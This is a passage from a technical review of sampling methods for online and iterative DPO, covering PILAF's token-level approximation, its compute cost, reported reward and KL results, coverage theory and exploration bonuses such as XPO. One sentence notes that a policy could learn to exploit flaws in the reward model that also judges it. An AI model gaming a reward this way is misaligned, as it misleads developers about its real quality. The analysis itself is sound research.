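| Token-level $\pi_\theta^+$ or $\pi_\theta^-$ | 50% |

With exact tilting, 94% of tilted pairs would compare an A response with a B response, but with token-level tilting only half do. That is the same share as under plain sampling, so the sampler does not correct for the gap between the two kinds of response. This is close to the worst case, because all the disagreement follows one opening token. If the disagreement were spread evenly over all responses, the error would mostly disappear.

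Feng and colleagues call the token-level rule an approximation and cite a proposition by Liu and colleagues for the proof, but that proposition shows only that the token-level product of powers equals a softmax of mixed logits. Liu and colleagues also introduce the rule as an approximation, because the sequence-level policy is intractable. Shi and colleagues justify logit mixing with an argument that relies on greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token, so a constant shared by all candidates does not affect the choice. But they generate training responses by random sampling at temperature 0.7, where the constants do matter.

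The size of the error for real models depends on what one combines. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, multiplied GPT-2's probabilities after "My favorite physicist is" by those after "My favorite author is", hoping to get people who are both. They scored 200 completions with the token-level product and with the product of whole-string probabilities. The token-level product gave too much weight to generic text such as "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." Its correlation with the model's probabilities after a prompt asking for a physicist and author was 0.090, compared with 0.958 for the string-level product.

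PILAF should suffer less from this, since it raises its second model to a power of only ±0.1 and the first model was trained from the second. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) reports a more favourable result for the token-level shortcut. Its method multiplies a model's answer probabilities across several reasoning traces. Adding a sequence-level correction mostly changed the wording of the answers and had little effect on task behaviour. However, answers are often short, so there are few positions over which errors could build up.

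Liu and colleagues ran the closest test, since they mixed an aligned model with its own reference. On summaries of Reddit posts, they compared mixed models with models retrained from scratch at the corresponding KL weight. The win rates generally agreed well, even for powers of the aligned model up to 10. In other demonstrations, text lost coherence at powers of 5 and 10, far above the 1.1 and 1.5 used here. These results are good evidence that the tilted policies produce usable responses, but weaker evidence about the gradient. The gradient depends on how often each pair of responses occurs, and two models with the same win rate can distribute their responses quite differently.

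Extra computation can correct the error. The sampling code can compute every $Z_t^+$ as it generates, so it can calculate how far each response's probability is off, up to a constant shared by all responses to the prompt. Chan and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, which generates several partial responses in parallel, weights them by this discrepancy, and periodically drops low-weight ones and copies high-weight ones. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) instead uses a Metropolis-Hastings procedure, which generates complete responses and accepts or rejects each in turn. Both methods converge on the intended distribution but need several candidates for every response they deliver, and Feng and colleagues use neither.

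### The fair coin and the missing weights

PILAF sets $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ to 1, so T-PILAF's mixing probability $Z^+Z^-/(1+Z^+Z^-)$ becomes one half. Feng and colleagues argue that $e^{r_\theta}$ stays close to 1 when $\beta$ is small enough, but at $\beta=0.1$ the approximation fails for $Z^+$ and $Z^-$ individually. If the implicit reward averages 3.52 on a prompt, as it did overall for the plain-sampling model, whose KL divergence was 35.20, then $Z^+$ is at least $e^{3.52}\approx34$.

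The mixing probability is less sensitive, because it needs only the product $Z^+Z^-$, and a shift in all the implicit rewards for a prompt cancels there. The spread is what counts. If implicit rewards under the current policy followed a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the product would be $e^{s^2}$:

| Standard deviation $s$ | $Z^+Z^-$ | Exact share of tilted pairs | Relative weight of a pair with gap 4 under a fair coin |
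|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.28 | 56% | 88% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 9.49 | 90% | 25% |
| 2 | 54.6 | 98% | 10% |

The last column gives the weight per unit of reward error, relative to a pair on the same prompt with no implicit gap. It assumes small errors and exact sequence-level tilting. T-PILAF reaches the target of 100%, while plain sampling gives 7%. A fair coin therefore corrects most of the mismatch when the spread is small but very little when it is large, which is when the mismatch is worst.

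If the log ratio were normally distributed, the KL divergence would also determine the spread. The reference probabilities must sum to one, so the variance of the log ratio would be twice its mean, giving $s=\beta\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. For a KL divergence of 35.20, $s\approx0.84$ and the exact share is 67%. A typical implicit gap would be about 1.2. At that gap, plain sampling gives a pair 71% of the weight it should have relative to a pair with no gap, and PILAF's fair coin gives it 90%. By this estimate, both the mismatch and the error from the fair coin are moderate in these experiments. However, real log ratios may have heavier tails than a normal distribution, and some prompts may have a much larger spread than the average over prompts indicates.

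Losing the weight $w(x)$ is also worst for those prompts. T-PILAF would weight a prompt with $s=1.5$ about 4.6 times as heavily as one with $s=0.5$.

Top-p sampling and temperatures other than 1 change the distribution further, and the theorem covers neither. Feng and colleagues use top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95, which discards the least likely tokens at each step and so violates the full-support condition. They sample at temperature 1.0 in online DPO and 0.7 in iterative DPO. Applied to the mixed logits, a temperature of 0.7 changes PILAF's powers of the current and reference policies to 1.57 and −0.14 for one response, and 1.29 and 0.14 for the other. At the same temperature, plain pairs come from $\pi_\theta^{1.43}$, while the gradient of $J$ averages over $\pi_\theta$ itself.

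PILAF is the same as plain sampling until the current policy moves away from the reference. Feng and colleagues therefore trained one model for a full round with plain sampling and started every method in their iterative comparison from that model.

### What the extra model costs

If one unit of work is one model generating one response, a plain pair takes two units. A tilted pair takes four, because both models must process every token of both responses. PILAF chooses between the two kinds of pair with a fair coin, so it averages three units per pair. This is 1.5 times the compute of plain sampling, while best-of-8 takes eight units. The number of labels per pair doesn't change, but where labels are cheap, PILAF should be compared with plain sampling that uses up to 50% more pairs.

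Logit mixing needs the reference policy at every token, whereas the DPO loss needs it only after a response is finished, so both models have to be in memory and advance together during generation. Liu and colleagues estimate that this takes twice the decoding time and memory of a single model. They also tried averaging the two models' parameters instead of mixing their logits, which leaves only one model to run. This worked, but reduced performance. For PILAF, the equivalent would be to generate from a model with parameters $1.1\,\theta-0.1\,\theta_{\text{ref}}$, which avoids the extra passes but adds another approximation.

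The two models must also share a vocabulary, which they do when one starts as a copy of the other. Feng and colleagues built PILAF on OpenRLHF, an open-source training framework. Shi and colleagues adapted the Online-RLHF code for iterative DPO and drew on code from an earlier project for the logit mixing. Both groups implemented the sampler by changing the generation code.

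## Measured effects on reward, drift and robustness

PILAF simplifies T-PILAF in several ways, so the theorem doesn't establish how well PILAF works in practice. Feng et al. and Shi et al. each trained language models with their own sampler and found that it beat plain sampling. The margins are less certain than they appear from the headline figures, and most of PILAF's margin comes from the trained model staying closer to the reference policy.

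### PILAF in iterative and online DPO

Feng and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Fine-tuning on the dataset's preferred responses produced the reference policy. They labelled response pairs by converting scores from the reward model Skywork-Reward-8B into Bradley-Terry preferences. All runs used $\beta=0.1$, and the same reward model scored the trained models' responses to about 8,550 test prompts.

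Feng and colleagues compared PILAF with plain, hybrid and best-of-8 sampling, using implicit reward to rank the best-of-8 candidates. The hybrid runs also used the extra exploration term that Xie and colleagues add to the loss, so they don't isolate the effect of sampling. The iterative comparison covers only the second round, and within each setting all methods start from the same model. These results come from the February 2025 preprint of the paper, which was published that July at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

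| Sampler | Iterative: reward | KL | $J$ | Online: reward | KL | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Best-of-8 | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
| Hybrid | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.07 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

The preprint reports $J=-8.96$ for hybrid sampling in the online setting, but the reward and KL divergence it reports give −6.42 − 1.65 = −8.07, so at least one of the three numbers is wrong. The table above uses −8.07. Hybrid sampling ranks last in that setting with either value.

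PILAF has the highest $J$ in both settings. In the iterative setting, it beats plain sampling by 1.38, of which 1.02 (about three quarters) comes from lower drift, measured by KL divergence, and 0.36 from higher reward. In the online setting, it beats plain sampling by 0.69, of which 0.61 (nearly nine tenths) comes from lower drift and 0.08 from higher reward.

A developer can also reduce drift under plain sampling by raising $\beta$ or stopping earlier, so a lower final KL divergence does not by itself show that a sampler is better. Comparing rewards at equal KL divergence is more useful. Feng and colleagues evaluated each model every 50 steps and plotted reward against KL divergence. In the online setting, they report a clearly better trade-off for PILAF than for plain or hybrid sampling.

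In online training, best-of-8 sampling followed almost the same reward-KL curve as PILAF, but PILAF was further along it by the end. PILAF's final reward was 0.66 higher and its KL divergence 3.07 higher, for a net advantage of 0.35 in $J$. A longer best-of-8 run might have caught up, although best-of-8 pairs take far more computation to generate.

Feng and colleagues do not report the number of seeds or the spread between runs. The test set is large, so the scores of each finished model are probably precise, but a second training run could produce a model with different scores. A reward difference of 0.08 could easily be chance. A KL difference of 10 is harder to attribute to chance, and PILAF also has the highest $J$ in a third setting, described below. If the four samplers were equally good and the runs independent, the probability that a given sampler would come first in all three settings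 would be 1 in 64.

Using the same model as both labeller and judge suits a test of the theory, because $J$ is defined by the reward behind the labels. It is a much weaker test of quality, because a policy that learned to exploit flaws in the Skywork model would also earn a higher reward. The Skywork model is itself a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, so it may share weaknesses with the policy it scores. Feng and colleagues used no human labels and only one model size, and leave larger models and human labelling to future work.

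The choice between iterative and online training seems to matter more than the choice of sampler. With plain sampling, $J$ was 6.57 higher online than in the iterative setting, a difference nearly five times PILAF's gain in the iterative setting. Fresher responses may not explain the whole difference, because the sampling temperature also differed and the starting model may have too.

### The claimed 40% saving

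In the iterative setting, PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards about halfway through training. Feng and colleagues put the reduction in training time at around 40%, and say that it directly reduces the labels and computation needed.

Stopping at 60% of the run doesn't directly save labels, because iterative DPO labels the whole batch before training on it. To save labels, a developer would have to collect a smaller batch from the start, which Feng and colleagues did not test.

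The number of passes over the data also matters. The paper's appendix gives two epochs for all DPO training, but its introduction describes collecting new data after each full epoch. If the second round made two passes, the model had trained on every labelled pair once by the halfway point. If it made only one pass, a batch with 60% of the pairs might have been enough.

Even then, PILAF would reduce generation by only 10%. A PILAF pair takes 1.5 times as much generation as a plain pair, so 60% as many pairs would need 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 times as much. Labelling and gradient steps would still fall by 40%. These figures compare the methods at equal reward. Because PILAF also drifts less than plain sampling, it probably reaches plain sampling's final $J$ even sooner.

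### Starting from an overfitted policy

To test robustness, Feng and colleagues ran online DPO from a model that had overfitted a fixed dataset of responses from other sources:

| Sampler | Reward | KL | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −3.95 | 39.85 | −7.93 |
| Best-of-8 | −4.49 | 27.90 | −7.28 |
| Hybrid | −6.00 | 18.20 | −7.82 |
| PILAF | −3.54 | 26.45 | −6.19 |

PILAF beats plain sampling by about 1.75 here, the largest margin of the three settings, and 0.41 of that comes from reward. Compared with their results from the ordinary start, plain sampling ended with a lower $J$ and PILAF with a slightly higher one.

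All four methods finished with more reward and more drift than in the ordinary online runs, so the overfitted model may have been a distant starting point rather than a bad one. A distant start should favour PILAF, because plain sampling misweights pairs most when implicit gaps are wide. Across the three settings, PILAF's gain grows with the drift of plain sampling, from 0.69 at a KL divergence of 21.50 to 1.38 at 35.20 and 1.75 at 39.85. This is weak support, since there are only three points and most of the gain is itself a difference in KL divergence.

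During training, the KL divergence under plain sampling rose quickly while the reward improved more and more slowly. Under PILAF, the divergence fluctuated at first and then settled. Feng and colleagues hypothesise that their sampler explores enough to escape a poor region of the loss landscape, but they don't test this separately.

They also present the experiment as a check on their statistical theory, which concerns the error left by a limited number of labels $n$. Let $\hat\theta$ be the estimated parameters, $\theta^*$ the parameters of $\pi^*$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the reward gradient over responses from $\pi^*$, averaged over prompts. Near the optimum, the shortfall in the true objective is

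$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\hat\theta})\approx\frac{1}{2\beta}\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*).$$

With T-PILAF, the covariance of $\hat\theta$ is at most a constant $C$ times $\Sigma^{-1}/n$, so the estimate is most precise in the directions where an error would increase the shortfall most. The $\Sigma^{-1}$ cancels the $\Sigma$ in the expression for the shortfall, so for a model with $d$ parameters the average shortfall is at most about $Cd/(2\beta n)$.

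This approximation requires many more labels than parameters. The experiments had about 8 billion parameters and 161,000 training prompts, so with one labelled pair per prompt, the ratio of parameters to labels, $d/n$, is around 50,000. An overfitted policy is also unlikely to be near the optimum. The result is encouraging for PILAF, but it can't confirm the theorem because the experiments are far from meeting its conditions.

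### Convergence speed in small problems

Shi and colleagues studied speed, first in theory and then in simulations. Their theorems assume exact gradients, oracle rewards between 0 and 1, and a separate parameter for each response. After $T$ steps, the largest error in any reward difference is at most

$$0.588^{\,T}\ \text{ with uniformly drawn pairs},\qquad 0.611^{\,2^T-1}\ \text{ with their mixed sampler}.$$

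After five steps, these bounds are 0.07 and about 0.0000002. In a constructed case with three responses, uniform sampling cannot converge faster than a linear rate, meaning each step removes at most a roughly constant share of the error.

The mixed sampler converges quickly because it cancels the sigmoid slope, so each step shrinks every pair's error by the same factor, apart from a second-order remainder. With a learning rate of $1/(\beta^2 m)$, where $m$ is the number of possible responses, a single step removes the first-order error and leaves an error proportional to its square. A smaller learning rate leaves a fixed fraction of the error after each step, so convergence is linear again. Language-model training uses small steps and shared parameters, so it probably gets little of this advantage.

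Noise limits the speed further. When the gradients are noisy but correct on average, Shi and colleagues prove only that the mixed sampler with its rejection step reduces the typical error to 14 times the noise scale. They tested the samplers on simulated problems with 20 possible responses, normally distributed rewards and $\beta=3$. The mixed sampler clearly beat uniform sampling when the gradients were exact and kept an advantage when they were noisy. Both the theorems and the simulations use uniform sampling as the baseline, which differs from plain sampling from the policy once the policy favours some responses over others.

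### Two smaller language models

In their language-model experiments, Shi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on Safe-RLHF, a dataset about safe and helpful answers, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Iterative-Prompt, a set of general instructions. They used 10,000 prompts from each dataset for training and 2,000 for testing. They ran every method for three rounds and repeated the second and third rounds with three random seeds. The same reward model supplied the preference probabilities for training and judged each trained model's responses against those of the reference policy.

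Results on the test prompts after the third round, with the spread across seeds:

| Sampler | Safe-RLHF: reward | Win rate | Iterative-Prompt: reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference policy | −1.372 ± 0.001 | 73.3 ± 0.5% | 2.101 ± 0.053 | 79.0 ± 0.9% |
| Plain | −0.989 ± 0.014 | 78.3 ± 0.2% | 3.132 ± 0.315 | 83.5 ± 0.9% |
| Hybrid | −1.039 ± 0.111 | 78.7 ± 0.2% | 2.490 ± 0.160 | 82.1 ± 1.3% |
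| Shi and colleagues' sampler | −0.903 ± 0.017 | 80.7 ± 0.8% | 3.321 ± 0.319 | 84.4 ± 1.7% |

Their paper reports main improvements of 7.4 and 5.4 points over "vanilla DPO", which here means drawing both responses from the reference policy. Most of that improvement comes from using the current policy. The advantage over plain sampling from the current policy is 2.4 points on Safe-RLHF and 0.9 points on Iterative-Prompt, and the 0.9-point difference is well within the spread across seeds.

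The Safe-RLHF advantage exceeds the spread, but it nearly disappears on the training prompts, where the win rates are 81.4 ± 0.6% and 80.9 ± 0.3%. The new sampler may generalise better to unseen prompts. The choice of test prompts could also have contributed to the advantage by chance. With 2,000 prompts, a single win rate near 80% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and extra training seeds don't reduce it. Judging both models on the same prompts removes some, but not all, of this error from the comparison.

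The advantage also appeared late. After the second round, the two samplers had the same average reward on Safe-RLHF, −1.490, and their win rates on Iterative-Prompt differed by 0.2 points. At that point hybrid sampling was ahead of both on Iterative-Prompt, at 80.3%, but it fell behind in the third round. The late advantage could be explained by the implicit gaps widening with training. If so, PILAF's second-round results could understate its benefit, but a trend over two rounds is too short to rely on.

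Shi and colleagues describe the computation budget as equal across methods, but if each method generates the same number of pairs, that budget can't include the extra passes for logit mixing. Drawing 70% of pairs from the tilted policies, as they did on Safe-RLHF, takes 1.7 times as much computation for generation as plain sampling. Drawing all pairs that way, as they did on Iterative-Prompt, takes twice as much.

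The paper shows drift only as curves of reward against KL divergence, on a subset of the test prompts, and describes its method as the best at balancing the two. It doesn't give the underlying numbers, so reward and drift can't be separated as they can in PILAF's results. It also acknowledges that reward-model scores are not enough, and that limited resources prevented evaluation on public benchmarks.

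No published study compares the two samplers, so it is unknown whether the earlier one's much stronger tilt helps or hurts. Feng and colleagues left out the earlier sampler because it has more hyperparameters to tune.

### Large rewards and restricted policies

A limited search of papers from mid-2025 to October 2026 found no test of either sampler by an outside group. The closest follow-up is *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025), which all three designers of the earlier sampler co-wrote. It compares DPO with RLHF and identifies conditions under which PILAF's sampler is not enough.

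One such condition is a large reward scale. They prove a version of the alignment theorem for a single prompt and bound the second-order deviation. If the reward differences are off by at most 0.5, increasing the range of oracle rewards from 1 to 4 makes the bound on the deviation's coefficient about 14 times as large. In experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and three seeds, they multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4. RLHF had a clear advantage over online DPO at the larger scale. They describe the online runs only as following the practice of two earlier papers, so the result supports the general concern about large rewards but isn't a clean test of PILAF.

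The other condition is a policy too restricted to represent $\pi^*$. Shi, Song and colleagues construct a problem in which online DPO with PILAF's exact sampler ends with a lower $J$ than RLHF, and no higher than offline DPO. The alignment theorem already allows for this. Training stops where the loss gradient is zero, and at such a point

$$\nabla_\theta J=\frac{\bar Z}{\beta}\,T_2.$$

If the policy can fit every reward difference, the errors vanish and so does $T_2$. A restricted policy keeps some errors, so $T_2$ generally stays nonzero and training stops where $J$ could still rise. In the paper's GPT-2 experiments, RLHF outperformed online DPO when the first half of the model's layers were frozen and the reward model was perfect. Online DPO outperformed RLHF when the policy was unrestricted and the reward model was weak.

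### Why the drift falls

Nobody has established why PILAF drifts less than plain sampling. Plain sampling gives too little weight to pairs with wide implicit gaps, and one conjecture is that this also weakens the KL penalty's pull towards the reference. PILAF samples more of these pairs, which would restore the pull.

The second-order error could strengthen this effect. It makes T-PILAF shrink exaggerated gaps more strongly than it widens understated ones, which should reduce drift more than it raises reward. The measured gains fit this pattern, but PILAF's fair coin weakens the correction, so the size of the effect in practice is unclear.

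A comparison across samplers also fits this conjecture. Plain sampling had the highest KL divergence in all three of Feng and colleagues' settings, and each of the other methods favours pairs with wide implicit gaps. Best-of-8 selects such pairs directly and uses no responses from the reference policy, yet it drifted least in the ordinary online setting. Labels on reference-like responses therefore can't fully explain low drift, although they may contribute to it in hybrid sampling.

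PILAF uses the reference policy when sampling responses but optimises the current policy alone. Its tilts towards and away from the reference cancel on average over a pair, so mixing in the reference does not simply hold the trained policy in place. *LAPO* (2026) comes closer to doing that. It averages the logits of the trained and reference policies, generates responses from the mixture, and uses reinforcement learning to optimise the mixture, without a KL penalty. The reference policy then influences every token, which is meant to prevent the format of responses from degrading.

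PILAF's lower drift could also arise because more varied samples lead to a less concentrated policy. Chen and colleagues show that sampling which leans further towards already favoured responses increases the average gaps that DPO learns, while more exploratory sampling reduces them. Their result for DPO covers only small changes to the sampler. By their equivalence theorem, the effect also disappears with unlimited labels if preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model, as the simulated labels did here. The effect could therefore explain PILAF's lower drift only if data or model capacity was limited.

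A direct test would estimate the gradients of the loss and of $J$ from the same model during training and measure the angle between them. This is feasible because the reward model supplies the oracle rewards, but neither group reports such a test. Recording how often the implicit gaps exceed the oracle gaps would also help test the first conjecture. If it is right, PILAF should reduce this excess more than plain sampling does.

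## Choosing pairs for exploration or uncertainty

Gradient alignment concerns only the next step from the current policy. Some samplers instead aim to find good responses that the policy rarely generates, or to reduce the number of labels needed by comparing only the responses from which the policy has most to learn. Neither aim requires the loss gradient to align with the gradient of $J$, and some of these methods make the two less aligned.

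### Good responses that never appear

Suppose that $\beta=0.1$ and that one response to a prompt has an oracle reward of 2, while all others have a reward of 0. The reference policy generates the excellent response with probability $10^{-7}$. The best policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the odds of that response by $e^{20}$, so it generates it 98% of the time. But training starts from the reference policy, so plain sampling needs about five million pairs, on average, before the excellent response appears once. Until then, every label compares two equally good responses, so on average the labels do not change the policy.

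A perfectly aligned gradient wouldn't help, because the gradient of $J$ weights each response by its current probability, which makes its component for the excellent response only about $2\times10^{-7}$. T-PILAF is the same as plain sampling at this point. If training on other prompts raised the probability a hundredfold, PILAF's upward tilt would add a factor of about 1.6 and the stronger tilt of Shi and colleagues a factor of 10, but the response would still be very rare under either.

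Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that this can happen with only two possible responses. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, they construct a reference policy from which online DPO can stay at least 1/8 short of the best $J$ for its first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ pairs. That is only about 6 pairs at $\beta=0.05$, but about 134,000 at $\beta=0.01$. The probability of this failure doesn't vanish as $\beta$ shrinks. Iterative and offline DPO fail in the same way. The proposition doesn't cover $\beta=0.1$, the value Feng and colleagues used, although in the example above larger reward differences cause the same problem at that value.

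### Coverage

*Coverage* measures how well one distribution represents the responses that another might generate. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, use it to compare offline DPO with RLHF. Their strongest condition, *global coverage*, requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}$$

for every policy the model could become, every prompt and every response. If some policy could generate the excellent response every time, $C_{\text{glo}}$ would be at least $10^7$ in the example.

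Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the implicit reward over the reference policy's responses. Song and colleagues show that offline DPO falls short of the best $J$ by at most a multiple of $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The coverage constant is smaller for RLHF. If the reward model's output is at most $R'$ in absolute value, the KL penalty keeps the trained policy within a KL divergence of $2R'/\beta$ from the reference, so only policies within that range need coverage. This constant can still be very large, because two policies with a moderate KL divergence can assign exponentially different probabilities to a rare response.

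Without global coverage, DPO can fit the labelled responses almost perfectly and still reach $J=-\infty$. In a milder example with $\beta=0.1$, the reference policy gives two responses a probability of nearly one half each and a third response a probability of $e^{-100}$. The two common responses both have a reward of 0. If their implicit rewards both fall by 0.01 from their values under the reference policy, the difference between them stays the same, so the DPO loss on this pair doesn't change. But 9.5% of the probability moves to the third response, the KL divergence rises to 9.2, and $J$ falls by 0.92 even if the third response is as good as the others.

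Plain online sampling corrects this failure, because the policy now generates the third response about once in ten attempts and the labeller sees it. It doesn't help with a good response that neither policy generates. Coverage therefore explains part of the advantage of online over offline training, but poor coverage can limit online training too.

Song and colleagues also reduce the drift without new labels. Their method, HyPO, trains on stored pairs and adds a KL penalty that it estimates from fresh, unlabelled responses. On summaries of Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it lowered the KL divergence from 68.95 to 48.98 and raised the win rate from 44.39% to 50.50%. HyPO uses the fresh responses only to measure drift, and the coverage theorems don't extend to methods that label them.

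### Adding optimism to the loss

Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), the method of Xie and colleagues, pushes the policy away from the reference policy's usual responses. Each iteration draws a hybrid pair, in which $\tilde y$ is the response from the reference policy. After labelling the pair, XPO refits the policy to all the pairs so far:

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\pi}\left\{\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)-\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\sigma\big(r_\pi(x_i,y_i^w)-r_\pi(x_i,y_i^\ell)\big)\right\}.$$

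Here $r_\pi$ is the implicit reward of policy $\pi$. With $\alpha=0$, this is DPO on hybrid pairs. A positive $\alpha$ also lowers the probability of the reference policy's responses, whether they were preferred or rejected.

This amounts to optimism about what the policy could achieve. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

$$V^*(x)=r^*(x,\tilde y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(\tilde y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tilde y\mid x)},$$

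where $V^*(x)=\beta\log Z(x)$ is the highest value of $J$ attainable on the prompt. If another policy takes the place of $\pi^*$, the right-hand side is roughly the value that its implicit rewards imply. The reward of $\tilde y$ is fixed, so a lower probability for $\tilde y$ means a higher implied value. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, XPO therefore chooses one with a high implied value. This policy generates untested responses more often. If they turn out to be bad, the next labels push them back down.

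With two responses, the probability taken from one can only go to the other. A language model could instead move it to any of countless useless strings. *Coverability* measures how serious this problem is. It asks for the smallest coverage constant that any sampling distribution could achieve, where Song and colleagues' condition uses the reference policy. For one prompt it equals

$$C_{\text{cov}}=\sum_y\max_{\pi}\pi(y\mid x).$$

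With two responses, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at most 2, however poor the reference policy is. If the model could concentrate on any one of $m$ responses independently, $C_{\text{cov}}$ would be $m$, and XPO's guarantee would be little better than that of trying every response. XPO is efficient only when the structure of the model rules out most of these concentrated policies.

Suppose the model can represent $\pi^*$, rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and implicit rewards never exceed $V_{\max}$ in absolute value. With a suitable $\alpha$, the best policy $\hat\pi$ found over $T$ labelled pairs satisfies, with high probability and up to constants and smaller logarithmic factors,

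$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim(V_{\max}+R_{\max})\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\log|\Pi|}{T}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model can represent. Halving the bound takes about four times as many labels. The factor $e^{1/\beta}$ that makes plain sampling so slow is absent, but $e^{2R_{\max}}$ is already about 22,000 at $R_{\max}=5$. The theorem also assumes that every iteration finds the exact minimum of a non-convex objective, which Xie and colleagues expect to become harder as $\beta$ shrinks.

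Adding optimism reduces gradient alignment by design. At $\pi^*$ the DPO part of the gradient is zero, but the optimism term still lowers the probability of the reference policy's responses. In the theorem, $\alpha$ is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, so this bias is small in a long run.

### Three relatives of XPO

*Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) derives nearly the same loss differently. Its method, SELM, starts from a reward model that must both fit the labels and assign a high reward to some response. Replacing the reward model with the policy produces the same penalty on the log probability of reference responses. In practice, SELM generates one new response per prompt, ranks it with two stored ones and trains on the best and worst of the three. It also replaces the reference policy after every round, which changes $J$.

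*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO; Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) covers offline as well as online training. VPO adds the highest attainable value of $J$ to the reward-fitting objective online and subtracts it offline. Preference labels can't determine this value because they depend only on reward differences, so VPO requires the reward to average zero over a chosen *calibration policy*. The resulting DPO loss pushes the policy away from the calibration policy online and towards it offline. Cen and colleagues interpret XPO and SELM as versions of VPO with different calibration policies.

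Thompson sampling represents uncertainty explicitly. It randomly draws a reward function that is plausible given the labels so far, then picks the best response under that function. When the labels leave the reward function uncertain, different draws favour different responses, so the method explores. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Dwaracherla and colleagues that approximates the draw with an ensemble of reward models. This leaves the DPO loss unchanged but requires training several reward models, and Xie and colleagues point out that the method doesn't update the language model itself.

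The optimism term has improved chat benchmarks slightly. Both XPO and SELM ran for three rounds against iterative DPO with matching settings:

| Method and starting model | Benchmark | Iterative DPO | With optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, Llama-3-8B (fine-tuned only) | AlpacaEval | 27.33 | 29.35 |
| XPO, Llama-3-8B (fine-tuned only) | Arena-Hard | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| SELM, Zephyr-7B | AlpacaEval | 22.19 | 24.25 |
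| SELM, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval | 33.17 | 34.67 |

SELM's gains of 16.24 and 11.75 points are over the starting models, and iterative DPO accounts for most of them. SELM consistently beats iterative DPO by about two points, but Xie and colleagues warn that a different random seed can shift win rates by 3 to 4 points. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, the hybrid runs, which included the XPO term, had the lowest reward in all three settings.

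Benchmark scores can't show whether these models found responses that the reference policy almost never generates. Zhang and colleagues found that a larger $\alpha$ shifted SELM's responses towards higher rewards in the second round, but those rewards came from PairRM, the small model that also ranked the training responses. Too large an $\alpha$ made SELM perform worse on AlpacaEval.

### Labelling only selected pairs

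Active preference learning instead addresses a shortage of labels. The policy generates many candidates, and a selection rule decides which ones to label. This can find the excellent response in the earlier example only if that response is among the candidates.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, test a rule with two stages. It first ranks prompts by the entropy of the policy's responses, which it estimates from $M$ samples:

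$$H(x)\approx-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\pi_\theta\big(y^{(m)}\mid x\big).$$

High entropy means the policy spreads its probability over many responses. The formula doesn't divide by length, so it also favours prompts with long answers. Among the highest-ranked prompts, the rule then selects the pairs with the largest implicit reward margin, $|r_\theta(x,y^a)-r_\theta(x,y^b)|$.

This rule is only partly uncertainty-based, because a large margin means that the policy already predicts the winner confidently. If its predicted probability is accurate, the label on a pair with a gap of 4 carries about 0.13 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit for an even pair. Such a label is valuable mainly when the policy is confidently wrong.

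T-PILAF also favours pairs with wide implicit gaps, but it samples them more often instead of filtering out the rest. A filter gives no weight to pairs below its threshold and does not correct for the sigmoid slope among pairs above it. Selecting prompts by entropy also shifts the training prompts away from $\rho$, the distribution over which $J$ is averaged.

When the filter picks the widest-margin pair from all the candidates for one prompt, it picks the same pair as best-of-$N$ with implicit rewards. Feng and colleagues' best-of-8 runs had a higher $J$ than plain sampling in all three settings, but a lower reward in two of them. This is some evidence that wide-margin pairs help, mostly by limiting drift.

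### Do large margins speed up DPO?

Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, claim that pairs with large margins accelerate training, provided that the oracle's preferences and the policy both show the large margin. Their evidence is a pair of upper bounds on the smallest squared gradient of the DPO loss during training. They write $\tau$ for the inverse of $\beta$. With uniformly drawn pairs, the part of the bound that depends on the data contains the factor

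$$1+\gamma c_0,\qquad c_0=\sigma(\epsilon_0/\tau)\,\sigma(-\epsilon_0/\tau)-1,$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the threshold for a large margin and $\gamma$ is an upper limit on the share of pairs that pass it. Since $c_0$ is negative, more large-margin pairs mean a smaller bound.

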